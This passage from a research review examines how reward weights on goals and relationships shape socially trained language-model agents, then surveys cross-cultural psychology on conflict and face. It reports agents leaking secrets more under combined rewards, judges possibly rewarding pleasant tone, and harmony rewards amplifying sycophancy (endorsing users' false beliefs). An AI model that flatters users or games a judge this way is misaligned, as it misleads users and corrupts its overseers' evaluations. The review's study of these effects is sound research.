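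The falls in REL are harder to dismiss as evaluation noise. REL varied by only 0.02 to 0.12 between repeats in the SocialRL evaluations, while doubling the weight on GOAL lowered Sotopia-RL's REL by almost a full point. The three-reward weightings also rank in the same order on GOAL in both sets of scenarios. The trained agents therefore probably do differ, but training the same agent twice from different random starting points might produce differences just as large. Testing this would require several training runs per weighting.

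Yu and colleagues write in their main text that the choice of weights has little impact on performance, but in their appendix they write that changing the weights consistently hurts it. These claims are incompatible, and which one is right depends on whether the differences were mostly chance or real. Either way, the experiment doesn't support choosing weights for a particular culture, because an agent trained with double weight on relationships did worse at relationships.

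The clearest side effect was worse secret-keeping (SEC), which had no weight in the reward. On all 90 scenarios, agents trained on a single dimension averaged between -0.03 and -0.06 on SEC. The average fell to -0.61 with the combined reward and as low as -1.31 with unequal weightings. An agent that gave away a critical secret in about six out of a hundred conversations would average -0.61. The combined-reward agent may leak more partly because it talks more, averaging 77 words per utterance, compared with 52 for the agent trained on GOAL alone and 37 for the imitation-only agent. The overall score still rises because gains on other dimensions outweigh the leaks. The same could happen to anything else that people value but the reward omits, such as proper deference to an elder.

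Several later methods kept the same reward weights and changed other parts of training. *SAVOIR*, for example, uses Shapley values to divide credit among utterances. These values average what each contributor adds across all possible combinations.

### Rewards that change during a conversation

In SocialRL, Wang and colleagues drop the assumption that weights stay constant within a conversation. Their system scores each utterance on six dimensions:

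- Goal advancement and strategic positioning cover the agent's own aim.
- Relational attunement covers the other party's feelings and dignity, and persona consistency covers staying in character.
- Contextual coherence and turn quality cover whether the reply makes sense and reads well.

For each turn, a reward model generates two to four yes-or-no criteria per dimension, tailored to that turn, and the dimension's score is the fraction that the reply meets. The reward model also classifies the conversation as early, middle or late and sets the weights accordingly. The weights emphasize coherence, character and rapport in early turns, the goal and strategy in middle turns, and a balance between closing the matter and preserving the relationship in late turns. No weight may exceed 0.5. The weighted sum is multiplied by 0.3 on each turn, and the last turn adds a full-strength reward for final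 success.

The training algorithm is PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the remaining reward at each point in the dialogue. An utterance gets credit if the conversation then earns more reward than estimated. Rewards lose 5% of their value for each turn of delay, so success ten turns later still counts for about 60% (0.95 to the tenth power). A friendly opening can therefore earn credit for an agreement reached many turns later.

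The main test uses 259 scenarios from SOTOPIA-π, a collection of synthetic social tasks. A judge decides whether the agent achieved its goal, yes or no, and separately rates, on a scale from -1 to 1, how the other party's regard for the agent changed. The figures are averages over four opponents.

| Agent | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 42.3% | 0.311 |
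| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation only | 47.4% | 0.292 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SDPO | 43.9% | 0.310 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ArCHer (rewards outcomes only) | 41.6% | 0.294 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Sotopia-RL | 48.6% | 0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SocialRL | 52.3% | 0.358 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 50.8% | 0.151 |
| Qwen3-8B, SocialRL | 54.7% | 0.206 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, original | 52.4% | 0.239 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, SocialRL | 59.6% | 0.341 |
| Gemma-3-4B, original | 30.5% | -0.093 |
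| Gemma-3-4B, SocialRL | 52.3% | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.5, for reference | 69.0% | 0.388 |

SocialRL improved both goal achievement and the relationship measure for every model. When Wang and colleagues retrained Sotopia-RL on their own data, it raised goal achievement by 6.3 percentage points but lowered the relationship measure from 0.311 to 0.260, although both had risen in the original Sotopia-RL tests. The effect of a reward on relationships evidently depends on the data, the opponents and the judge as well as on the weights.

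Wang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B six times, leaving out a different reward dimension each time to find out what each one contributes, and tested the retrained models against GPT-5.5. They also tried fixed weight schedules and a version of GRPO adapted to whole dialogues.

| Version | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Full SocialRL | 63.3% | 0.516 |
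| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
| Without strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Without persona consistency | 62.0% | 0.456 |
| Without contextual coherence | 62.6% | 0.472 |
| Without turn quality | 63.1% | 0.481 |
| Uniform weights | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Preset weights, rapport first and goal last | 60.4% | 0.487 |
| Best constant weights from a search | 60.9% | 0.468 |
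| Full reward, trained with GRPO | 53.4% | 0.436 |

The best evidence so far that reward weights affect how an agent treats the other party comes from removing relational attunement from the reward. The agent still achieved 61.8% of its goals, a loss of 1.5 points, but the relationship measure fell to 0.401, lower than before any training. Someone who looked only at goals might consider the dimension dispensable, even though removing it would leave the agent's conversation partners noticeably worse off.

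Switching from PPO to GRPO with the same rewards lowered goal completion by 9.9 percentage points and relationship change by 0.080. Both drops were larger than any caused by replacing the stage-based weights with one of the three alternatives. Compared with uniform weights, the searched constant weights shift about a tenth of the total weight to the two goal dimensions, which raised goal completion by 2.2 percentage points and reduced relationship change by only 0.004.

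### What the order of stages assumes

Wang and colleagues vary the weights by the same rule for everybody. They take the order of stages from two American works, Robert Bales's *Interaction Process Analysis* (1950) and Mark Knapp's *Social Intercourse* (1978). In this order, a little rapport comes first, the agent then raises its business, and the matter closes within the same conversation, typically after 10 to 20 turns. By this standard, a person who considers it courteous to state their business at once would do things in the wrong order. So would someone who spends a first meeting entirely on getting acquainted, because they would make no progress on the goal in the middle of the conversation.

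In principle, the reward model could depart from the rule, since its input includes both characters' profiles and it can adjust the weights to the scene. But it is instructed to stay close to the default in uncertain cases. The comparison with the other schedules also doesn't show that the default order is better, because none of them puts the goal first and rapport later. The advantage of the stage-based weights could come simply from adjusting them turn by turn.

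The goal judge relies on a related assumption that people state their agreement explicitly. It counts a success only if it can quote the other party giving a clear yes or a firm commitment, and it treats a remark such as "That sounds nice" as a failure. This rule guards against mistaking politeness for consent, but it also lowers the scores of conversations between people who normally signal agreement without saying so.

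One published example illustrates the drawback. Ethan wants to speed up a board game that Benjamin is slowing down, and he has to raise the problem and suggest a solution without offending him. The untrained agent playing Ethan tells Benjamin to take his time. Benjamin then admits that he is holding everyone up and limits himself to one minute per turn. The game speeds up and the relationship score is +0.6, but the judge gives Ethan 0 for the goal because Benjamin came up with the solution. The trained agent proposes a timer, gets agreement on ninety seconds, and scores 1 for the goal and the same +0.6 for the relationship. An observer who values giving the other person room to correct himself might well prefer the first conversation.

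### Why goals and relationships rise together

If training on relationships alone improves goal completion, perhaps the two aims seldom conflict in these scenarios. In one case Yu and colleagues describe, Naomi wants Sophia to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. Sympathizing with Sophia and offering to sit near the fire help the friendship and are also the best way to get the blanket.

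The SocialRL results on harder scenarios support this explanation. On SOTOPIA-π, training raised both the goal and relationship scores in all 16 pairings of a trained model with an opponent. On the 14 hard SOTOPIA scenarios, it raised both scores in 10 pairings and moved them in opposite directions in 5, three of which had GPT-5.5 as the opponent. Against GPT-5.5, Qwen3-8B's goal score fell from 6.58 to 5.94 while its relationship score rose from -0.07 to 0.26. Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.36 goal points and lost 0.35 relationship points. The conflict appears when the scenario is difficult and the opponent is strong, so a benchmark of mostly easy scenarios will understate how much the weights matter.

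The judge may also be rewarding a pleasant tone on both dimensions. This is a concern for Sotopia-RL because GPT-4o both assigns the credit used in training and scores the final conversations. Its instructions count an utterance as effective for the goal if it draws a positive response from the other agent. Training with the combined reward produced goal scores 0.60 points higher than training with the GOAL reward when GPT-4o did the scoring, but only 0.09 points higher when humans did.

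A bias towards pleasantness cannot easily explain SocialRL's results, though. Its reward model is instructed not to confuse the other party's approval with progress, and its goal judge disregards friendly remarks that don't advance the goal, yet both measures still rose. The rarity of conflict is therefore the better explanation for SocialRL, while both causes probably contributed to Sotopia-RL's results.

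The simulated partners may also contribute, because a language model may readily agree to any polite request, even where a person would not. A pleasant tone would then achieve the goal in the simulation, and even an accurate judge would record a success.

An older experiment demonstrates how much this can matter. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trained agents to divide books, hats and balls with a partner who values the items differently. Each side can earn up to 10 points, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The agents were small recurrent networks, far weaker than current language models, but the study varied the reward explicitly and tested the results on people, with nearly 100 conversations for each of six agents. The selfish agents' reward was their own points. The fair agents' reward was

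own points - 0.75 × |own points - partner's points|

When a fair agent is ahead, its reward equals 0.25 times its own points plus 0.75 times the partner's, so a point for the partner is worth three of its own. When it is behind, a point for the partner lowers its reward. A fixed weight cannot represent this reward because the value of the partner's points depends on who is ahead.

People earned more with fair agents than with selfish ones (5.73 points versus 5.16), were more satisfied and liked them better. The agents' own points did not differ significantly. Selfish agents earned more from the deals they closed (6.79 points versus 6.28), but people walked away from them more often. People walked away from 20% of negotiations with the standard selfish agent, compared with 5 to 6% for the fair agents. The standard selfish agent had trained against a simulated partner that would accept almost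 any deal. That partner was built from human dialogues, about 80% of which ended in agreement. In one example, it settled for 0 points while the agent took 8.

Chawla and colleagues then trained another selfish agent against an uncompromising partner. People walked away from only 10% of its negotiations, and it achieved the highest joint score of all six agents, although its reward gave no weight to the partner's interests. It had learned that taking too much could leave it with nothing. A training partner's willingness to walk away therefore works like an implicit weight on the relationship. If people in different countries lose patience at different points, training with a simulated partner builds in one place's tolerance even when the explicit weights are neutral. Whether patience differs in this way cannot be determined from the study, because all its participants were American nationals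 who spoke English natively, a limit that Chawla and colleagues acknowledge.

### When rewarding harmony produces flattery

The obvious remedy for a score that neglects relationships is to give them more weight. The danger is that the agent learns to say what people want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Under light training pressure, the change in how often the model endorses the belief is approximately

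β × Cov(A, reward)

where β is the strength of the pressure and the covariance is taken over the replies that the model would have given before training. Endorsement increases if the endorsing replies earn more on average than the correcting ones. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits up:

Cov(A, total) = g × Cov(A, GOAL) + r × Cov(A, REL) + the other weighted terms

Raising the weight on relationships increases flattery whenever the judge gives flattering replies higher relationship scores. Rewards that favor flattery are common. Shapira and colleagues collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of many questions that contained a user's mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more frequent on those questions and less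 frequent on the others.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested a harmony reward directly. They had a language model write scoring instructions for 20 values, including social harmony, supportiveness and empathy. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to promote the value and another to promote its opposite. They then measured how often each copy agreed when it should have objected. A model trained with a neutral judge did this in 37.9% of cases. The copies that promoted the values averaged 39.9%, and those that promoted the opposites averaged 36.9%. The gap was 3.97 percentage points for social harmony and 5.98 for supportiveness.

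These effects are modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values likely to produce them. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The test also involved single replies to a user, so applying it to negotiations between two parties is an inference. But in the harmony instructions, the language model had turned a broad social value into a rule against contradicting people, and training rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A designer who raises REL for users in a supposedly harmony-loving culture could unintentionally do the same.

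Another protection, besides lowering the weight on relationships, is to penalize a reply only when it endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive such a penalty and prove that it is the smallest correction that stops training from making these endorsements more frequent. An agent could then still earn credit for tact. They have not yet tried the penalty in training, and it needs a reliable way of detecting endorsement, which is hard when a reply only hints at agreement.

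It is also unclear whether people want the flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed three datasets in which human raters chose between two answers. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries. When a user made an unfounded moral or interpersonal claim, raters in the public ranking Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The datasets differ in their questions and instructions as well as their raters, so culture may not explain the contrast.

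## Surveys of what people in different countries want from a conflict

Training experiments can show that a reward changes how an agent treats the other party, but they can't show which treatment people in a given country would prefer. Psychologists have studied these preferences mainly with questionnaires, in which people (usually students) recall a conflict and rate what mattered to them. The questionnaires don't measure how many relationship points would make up for a lost goal point, so anyone who wants to weight the two scores has to infer the weight from other answers.

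### Theories that predict different weights

In 1991 Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama proposed that people in different parts of the world think of themselves in two fundamentally different ways. As Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) summarise it in *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy*, the proposal is that Western cultures promote an independent self, which is separate from other people and stable across settings. People with this kind of self act on their own thoughts, feelings and goals. In the same account, other cultures promote an interdependent self, which is closely tied to other people and changes with the setting, and people with this kind of self try to fit in and maintain harmony. Markus and Kitayama expected independent people to put their own goals before those of others and interdependent people to sacrifice their own. In SOTOPIA's terms, independent people should want more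 weight on GOAL and interdependent people more weight on REL.

The communication researcher Stella Ting-Toomey built her face negotiation theory on the same contrast. It assumes that people everywhere try to protect face and that conflict puts it at risk. They may be concerned for their own face (self-face), for the other party's (other-face), or for both parties' and the relationship's (mutual-face). The theory predicts that people in individualist cultures care more about self-face and press their case, while people in collectivist cultures care more about other-face and avoid confrontation. Pointing out a scratch on the antique chair threatens the seller's face, so the theory predicts that a buyer from a collectivist culture will be more reluctant to do it.

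Ting-Toomey later made the theory less rigid. Her 2005 version, as Lun, Smith and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Need for approval from others and face concerns as predictors of interpersonal conflict outcome*, holds that a gap in status, a major issue or an opponent from outside one's own group can push people in any culture towards protecting themselves.

In Min-Sun Kim's conversational constraints theory, speakers balance five concerns when choosing their words: being clear, being effective, sparing the hearer's feelings, not imposing, and not making a bad impression. Kim expects people in individualist cultures to care more about clarity, and those in collectivist cultures more about feelings, imposition and impressions. Effectiveness matters almost everywhere. If that is right, people in different cultures differ less in how much they want to reach a goal than in what they will do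 to another person to reach it. Kim also describes part of the difference as a threshold, with speakers in collectivist cultures requiring a message to give more support to the hearer's face. A minimum REL score would represent this threshold better than a larger weight on REL.

Self-face and other-face both fall within REL, rather than dividing neatly between GOAL and REL, because REL also covers the agent's own standing. A buyer who refuses to back down may gain standing and lose goodwill, and the two effects can cancel out in the REL score. People who disagree about whose face matters more therefore disagree partly about what REL should measure, and changing the weight on REL cannot settle that.

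### What people remember wanting

In *Cultural values in conflict management*, Ohbuchi, Fukushima and Tedeschi (1999) asked American and Japanese students to rate their own past conflicts. The Americans strongly wanted to achieve justice, while the Japanese were more concerned about their relationships with others. Americans also preferred assertive tactics, and the Japanese preferred avoidance. These results are closer to what the theories predict than those of any other survey of conflict goals.

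But the goals in most SOTOPIA scenarios are not about justice. An earlier study, *Antecedents and Effects of Multiple Goals in Conflict Resolution* (Fukushima and Ohbuchi, 1996), distinguished four goals: relationship, identity, justice and resources. Getting a chair for $80 is a resource goal. Knowing that Americans care about fairness and Japanese people about the relationship is not enough to predict how many dollars either would give up to avoid a quarrel.

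Achieving justice also did not strongly satisfy the Americans, so Ohbuchi and colleagues concluded that justice was a means to something else. A designer therefore has to decide whether an agent should serve what people pursue, which would give justice a high weight for these students, or what satisfies them, which would give it a lower one.

*Face Concerns in Interpersonal Conflict* (Oetzel and Ting-Toomey, 2003) is the most detailed test of face negotiation theory. Its sample was 768 students: 208 in China, 206 in Japan, 169 in Germany and 185 in the United States. Each student recalled a conflict with someone of the same gender and cultural background and rated statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements covered the student's view of themselves, their concern for face and three ways of handling conflict. Two of these, dominating and integrating,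 correspond to competing and collaborating in Kilmann's scheme. The last column of the table gives the gap between the two groups divided by the standard deviation within them.

| Measure | Germany and US | China and Japan | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent self | 4.22 | 3.83 | -0.55 |
| Interdependent self | 3.15 | 3.23 | 0.11 |
| Concern for own face | 3.55 | 3.65 | 0.12 |
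| Concern for other's face | 3.15 | 3.43 | 0.40 |
| Dominating | 3.05 | 3.07 | 0.02 |
| Integrating | 3.22 | 2.97 | -0.30 |
| Avoiding | 2.16 | 3.03 | 0.90 |

The students in China and Japan were more concerned for the other person's face than those in Germany and the United States, as the theory predicts, but they were also slightly more concerned for their own, which it does not. Lun and colleagues nevertheless cite this study among those that found more concern for self-face in the United States and Germany. Both groups cared more about their own face than the other person's, by 0.40 points in Germany and the United States and 0.22 in China and Japan. The difference between these gaps is 0.18 points, or about a sixth of a standard deviation, which is small for a contrast that so much theory relies on.

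Whether a student came from the individualist or the collectivist pair of countries accounted for 17% of the variation in avoiding, but only 2% in integrating and none in dominating. Students' concerns for their own face and for the other person's accounted for 19% of the variation in dominating. Those who worried about their own face tended to dominate, while those who worried about the other person's tended to integrate or avoid. *An analysis of the relationships among face concerns and facework behaviors* (Oetzel, Garcia and Ting-Toomey, 2008) later found that face concerns were associated with much the same behavior in each of four cultures.

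Other surveys also found more avoidance in East Asia but differ from this one on dominance. Ting-Toomey and colleagues surveyed 965 students in 1991 for *Culture, Face Maintenance, and Styles of Handling Interpersonal Conflict*. Americans reported a more dominating style than Japanese and South Koreans did, while Chinese and Taiwanese students reported more obliging and avoiding. For *Conflict management style*, Morris, Leung and colleagues surveyed young managers in the United States, China, the Philippines and India. The Americans relied more on competing and the Chinese more on avoiding.

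Morris and colleagues attribute the Chinese managers' avoidance to the high value these managers placed on conformity and tradition, and the American managers' competing to the value they placed on individual achievement. So people may drop a subject because they think it proper, without any special concern for the other person. Raising the weight on REL would reward this only if the judge also recorded an improved relationship. An agent that changes the subject may well get a low GOAL score and a REL score of zero.

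### Coefficients that resemble weights

Instead of asking people what matters to them, researchers can calculate what their satisfaction depends on. In 1997 Kwan, Bond and Singelis, in *Pancultural explanations for life satisfaction*, did this with students in Hong Kong and the United States, using self-esteem and relationship harmony as predictors. The calculation, called a regression, finds the numbers a and b that best fit

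life satisfaction = constant + a × self-esteem + b × relationship harmony

Here b is the average difference in satisfaction between two people who have equal self-esteem but differ by one point in harmony. The formula looks like a reward with two weighted dimensions, and a / b looks like an exchange rate. Adding harmony to self-esteem improved the prediction, and harmony was more important relative to self-esteem in Hong Kong than in the United States, consistent with theories of collectivism.

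Related studies had similar findings. Diener and Diener, in *Cross-Cultural Correlates of Life Satisfaction and Self-Esteem*, surveyed 13,118 students in 31 nations and found that self-esteem and life satisfaction correlated at 0.47 overall, with a stronger link in more individualist societies. *The effects of self-efficacy and relationship harmony* compared adolescents in Hong Kong and the United States and found that self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to cope, was more strongly linked to depressive symptoms among the Americans. However, Leung, Moneta and McBride-Chang found that both self-esteem and relationship harmony predicted life satisfaction among 117 elderly Hong Kong residents.

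A regression coefficient is a poor substitute for a reward weight. Researchers usually report standardised coefficients, which give the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a predictor rises by one standard deviation. These coefficients depend partly on how much the predictor varies between people. Suppose a point of harmony adds 0.3 points of satisfaction in two countries, and satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1 in both. If harmony has a standard deviation of 1 in one country and 0.5 in the other, the standardised coefficients are 0.30 and 0.15, although a point of harmony is worth the same in both. A standardised coefficient is therefore closer to an effective weight than to a nominal one.

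Imprecise questions also make coefficients smaller. In Oetzel and Ting-Toomey's survey, the reliability of the other-face scale, roughly the share of its variation that is not random error, was 0.86 in the United States and 0.64 in China. If the outcome is measured perfectly, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the scale's reliability. A true correlation of 0.40 would therefore appear as 0.37 in the American sample and 0.32 in the Chinese one. That difference would come from measurement error and would not show that Chinese students cared less about the other person's face.

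The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Changing a reward weight changes the total score, but relationships and life satisfaction may be linked because people who are already satisfied with life describe their relationships more kindly. Self-esteem also differs from goal completion, and satisfaction with life as a whole differs from satisfaction with one conversation.

Lun and colleagues surveyed 5,064 students from 24 nations, divided into 29 samples, about a single recent conflict with a romantic partner, relative, friend or colleague. The students rated their concern for their own face and for the other person's, and how far they agreed that "the conflict was satisfactorily resolved". The statements about the other person's face included wanting to keep the peace and preserve the relationship, so they cover much of what REL measures. The table gives standardised coefficients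 for about half of the samples.

| Sample | Students | Concern for other's face | Concern for own face |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Iowa | 101 | 0.42 | -0.05 |
| US, South Carolina | 188 | 0.44 | -0.05 |
| Canada | 106 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| UK | 132 | 0.31 | -0.20 |
| Netherlands | 164 | 0.43 | -0.06 |
| Japan | 105 | 0.29 | -0.23 |
| China, Beijing | 180 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Hong Kong | 164 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
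| Malaysia | 132 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Saudi Arabia | 204 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Turkey | 96 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Brazil, Brasília | 446 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Brazil, São Paulo | 287 | 0.38 | -0.13 |
| Russia, Kazan | 537 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Russia, Moscow | 110 | 0.35 | -0.20 |

These coefficients suggest that concern for the other person goes with a good outcome almost everywhere, since the coefficient was positive in all 29 samples and statistically significant in 26. They are too imprecise to be read as weights showing how much the other person's face counts in each place. The coefficient was higher in Iowa than in Japan or Beijing, the reverse of the prediction, but in a sample of 100 students it has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way.

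Across all samples combined, a one-standard-deviation increase in concern for the other's face was associated with an outcome about 0.74 points better on the seven-point scale. This effect varied little between samples, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.12, and it did not change significantly with how strongly local norms emphasized not embarrassing others.

Results for concern for one's own face were less uniform, with a significantly positive coefficient in four samples and a significantly negative one in six. The differences do not follow an East-West divide. The two Russian samples have opposite signs, as do the two Brazilian ones. The makeup of the samples may explain some of this variation, since 93% of the Brasília sample were men, compared with 37% in São Paulo.

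Lun and colleagues' results do not contradict those of Kwan and colleagues, because contributing to a good life is different from contributing to a well-resolved quarrel. How well the quarrel was resolved is more relevant to scoring one episode, but the evidence for different weights on that outcome is weak. The evidence is also incomplete, because the survey did not ask whether the students got what they wanted and so has no counterpart to GOAL. Students who recalled a happy ending may also have remembered themselves as more considerate than they were.

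### Harmony as an end and harmony as a precaution

People who say that keeping the peace mattered to them may value the relationship, or they may want to avoid the trouble a quarrel would bring, such as a lost ally or a hostile family dinner. The psychologist Kwok Leung and his co-researchers drew this distinction in 2002 in their dualistic model of harmony. Lun and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that genuine concern for the relationship, together with concern that both sides reach their goals, leads to good outcomes.

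The two motives imply different scoring rules. A person who values the relationship for itself gains whenever REL rises. A person who only wants to avoid trouble loses when REL falls below zero but gains little when it rises above zero. Among agents A (GOAL 9, REL -1), B (GOAL 6, REL 3) and C (GOAL 7, REL 1), B ranked first under equal weights. If each REL point below zero instead subtracts three points from the GOAL score and points above zero add nothing, A gets 6, B gets 6 and C gets 7. The cautious person therefore prefers C, a compromise that no fixed positive weights on GOAL and REL could rank first.

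Most of the surveys don't separate the motives for avoiding conflict. A student who avoided an argument to spare a friend could give the same answers as one who avoided it to spare themselves. The findings of Morris and colleagues suggest that some avoidance in China has more to do with convention than with affection. If so, following the common advice to put more weight on relationships for East Asian users would reward agents for seeking warmth when the user wanted only to avoid friction.

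People may also want equally good relationships but differ over what produces them. In *How You Talk About It Matters* (2022), Chinese and European American participants imagined a romantic partner raising matters either directly or indirectly. Each group expected to be happier in the relationship when the partner used the style its own culture preferred, indirect for the Chinese and direct for the European Americans. Raters from the two groups could therefore agree on the weights and still give the same conversation different REL scores.

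### More than one kind of interdependence

The surveys so far mostly take for granted that cultures line up from independent to interdependent. Vignoles and colleagues tested this by writing a wider range of statements about the self, first for 2,924 students in 16 nations and then for 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. The answers did not fit one scale, or the two separate scales that most researchers use. They fitted seven:

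- being different from others or similar to them
- being self-contained or connected to others
- directing oneself or being receptive to influence
- relying on oneself or depending on others
- behaving consistently or varying with the setting
- expressing oneself or keeping harmony
- pursuing self-interest or being committed to others

The last of these is the closest these surveys come to the trade-off between GOAL and REL. One statement is "Your own success is very important to you, even if it disrupts your friendships", and others concern whether personal achievements or good relations with close people matter more. Even these don't show how much success people would give up to avoid a given amount of disruption, because they don't specify how much of either is at stake. The same person might agree when thinking of a career and a minor argument but disagree when thinking of a cheap chair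 and a lifelong friend.

Self-expression is a separate dimension, measured by statements about showing one's feelings even when that disturbs family harmony. So people who speak bluntly do not necessarily put their own success first. The seven dimensions do not reflect one underlying contrast, since cultures that scored as independent on one did not consistently do so on the others. Correlations between dimensions across cultures ranged from -0.89 to 0.88, and almost half were negative. Vignoles and colleagues conclude that Markus and Kitayama's picture of North America and East Asia was partly accurate but does not describe the rest of the world well.

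Latin America is a well-known exception, and Krys, Vignoles and colleagues (2022), in *Outside the “Cultural Binary”*, set out to explain why its collectivist societies foster independent selves. Some psychologists also divide collectivist cultures into those that stress face, where people take care not to embarrass others, and those that stress honour, where people defend their family's reputation. A person from an honour culture may be committed to the group and still think it right to confront someone who has insulted it. An agent that smooths over the insult would score well on REL with many judges, but the person might think the agent had let the family down.

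Doubts about the simpler contrast predate these studies. Vignoles and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, by Levine and colleagues and by Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier (2002), as evidence that surveys have repeatedly failed to find the expected gap between East and West. The review *Culture and Business*, however, concludes that results overall show Easterners to be collectivist and interdependent, and Westerners to be individualist and independent. But that conclusion covers several concepts at once, including holistic thinking, the habit of attending to context and connections. People can think holistically without being willing to pay a higher price to please a seller, so even a solid finding about the broader pattern would be weak evidence about the weights.

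Wealth and religion also make national differences harder to interpret. Across the 31 nations in Diener and Diener's survey, individualism correlated with wealth at 0.71, so a difference between individualist and collectivist countries may be a difference between rich and poor ones. *Self-construals predict personal life satisfaction with different strengths across societal contexts* found that self-reliance was associated with higher life satisfaction in poorer countries and lower satisfaction in richer ones. Feeling connected to others predicted satisfaction more strongly in countries with a Protestant heritage, many of which count as individualist. Someone who set weights from individualism scores alone would probably have expected the opposite of both findings.

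### How questionnaires distort comparisons between countries

People judge themselves against those around them, which psychologists call the reference-group effect. Suppose people in one country give way in about three disputes out of ten and people in another in about seven. Someone who gives way in five will seem considerate in the first country and stubborn in the second, and may answer a question about being considerate accordingly. If everyone judges themselves this way, the average answer can be the same in both countries even though behavior differs greatly.

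The effect mostly distorts averages. People within one country judge themselves by a similar standard, so a correlation between consideration and satisfaction remains meaningful there. The coefficients from Hong Kong and from the 29 samples are therefore less vulnerable than the averages for China and Japan. Researchers can reduce the effect by asking concrete questions, such as how many of their last ten disputes people gave way in, or how much money they would give up to stay on good terms.

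Researchers can also use the reference-group effect to excuse surveys that fail to show the expected differences. Vignoles and colleagues object that researchers often blame the sample or the questions for such results, which protects the theory from being disproved. The claim that a difference is real but hidden should carry weight only if the difference appears when researchers ask better questions.

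Response styles cause a different distortion, because people in some countries are more inclined to agree with a statement whatever its content. If this habit adds half a point to every answer, people there will appear to care more about both their own face and the other person's. Researchers can include pairs of opposite statements and subtract one answer from the other, which cancels the added half point. Vignoles and colleagues included such statements and modelled the habit separately, but most questionnaires on the independent and interdependent self have few or none.

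The same subtraction applies to Oetzel and Ting-Toomey's survey, so it is better to compare the balance between self-face and other-face than each average by itself. The habit cannot explain the survey's whole pattern, because students in China and Japan agreed more with statements about avoiding and less with statements about integrating.

Correcting for people's tendency to agree with survey statements can also distort the results. Lun and colleagues asked students how well three short statements, one each for dignity, honour and face, described the people around them. They then measured each answer relative to the same student's other answers. This removes the effect of a general tendency to agree, but it also means that a high score for face requires a lower score for at least one of the others. Across the samples, face and dignity correlated at -0.72, partly because of this method.

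### From a country's average to a weight

Even a perfectly measured country average is a limited guide to what individuals there want from a conflict. In the survey by Lun and colleagues, differences between samples made up about 11% of the variation in concern for one's own face, 10% for the other person's and 4% for how well the conflict ended. The rest was variation within samples.

If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from a sample one standard deviation above the average in concern for the other's face would show more concern than one from a sample one standard deviation below in about 68% of cases. Guessing from nationality would therefore be wrong nearly a third of the time, even with samples this far apart. Groups within a country can also differ. *Historical Sustenance Style and Social Orientations in China* found that Chinese Mongolians were more independent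 than Han Chinese.

A country's individualism score is at best a rough guide to its average concern for others. Lun and colleagues used a more specific measure, the local emphasis on not embarrassing people. It explained a little over a third of the differences between samples in concern for the other person's face, or about 4% of all the variation among students. Using it to predict one student's concern would reduce the typical error by about 2%. A general individualism score would probably do no better.

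These figures may understate the influence of culture. Random error in the answers counts as variation within samples, and removing it might raise the share of variation between samples from 10% to about 12%. Students in different countries may also be more alike than their grandparents are. A designer who has to choose one weight for a whole country still needs the average, however much individuals vary around it. A small shift in that weight could benefit more users than it harmed if the designer knew the right direction and did not make the shift too large.

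What people want from a conflict also depends on who it is with. In Lun and colleagues' survey, concern for the other person's face was 0.52 standard deviations higher in conflicts with a romantic partner than in conflicts at work, 0.31 higher with a friend and 0.19 higher with a relative. By comparison, a sample typically differed from the overall average by 0.31. Fukushima and Ohbuchi also found that familiarity with the other party strengthened relationship goals and made people more willing to comply, while a higher cost made them less willing. However, Oetzel and Ting-Toomey report that closeness and status had very little effect on how the students in their study behaved.

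The effect of culture can also depend on the setting. Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues argue that Americans pay less attention to indirect hints at work than elsewhere, while East Asians pay similar attention in both settings, so the two groups differ most at work. An older study cited by Lun and colleagues found that Chinese students shared rewards equally within their own group but according to contribution with outsiders. A single national weight would misrepresent exchanges both within the group and with outsiders.

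A country's individualism score can therefore suggest, at most, whether to raise or lower a weight for some relationships, but not by how much, because none of these surveys measured how much of a goal people would give up to preserve a relationship. On the present evidence, benchmark designers have better reason to use different weights for colleagues and romantic partners than for Americans and Japanese.

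## Negotiation experiments with people from different cultures

In a negotiation experiment, two people with partly opposed interests try to reach a deal. Researchers record what each person got and often also ask how each felt about the other. Because the two are measured separately, researchers can check whether people who felt better about each other also got less. This is closer to the trade-off between GOAL and REL than what a questionnaire about past conflicts measures.

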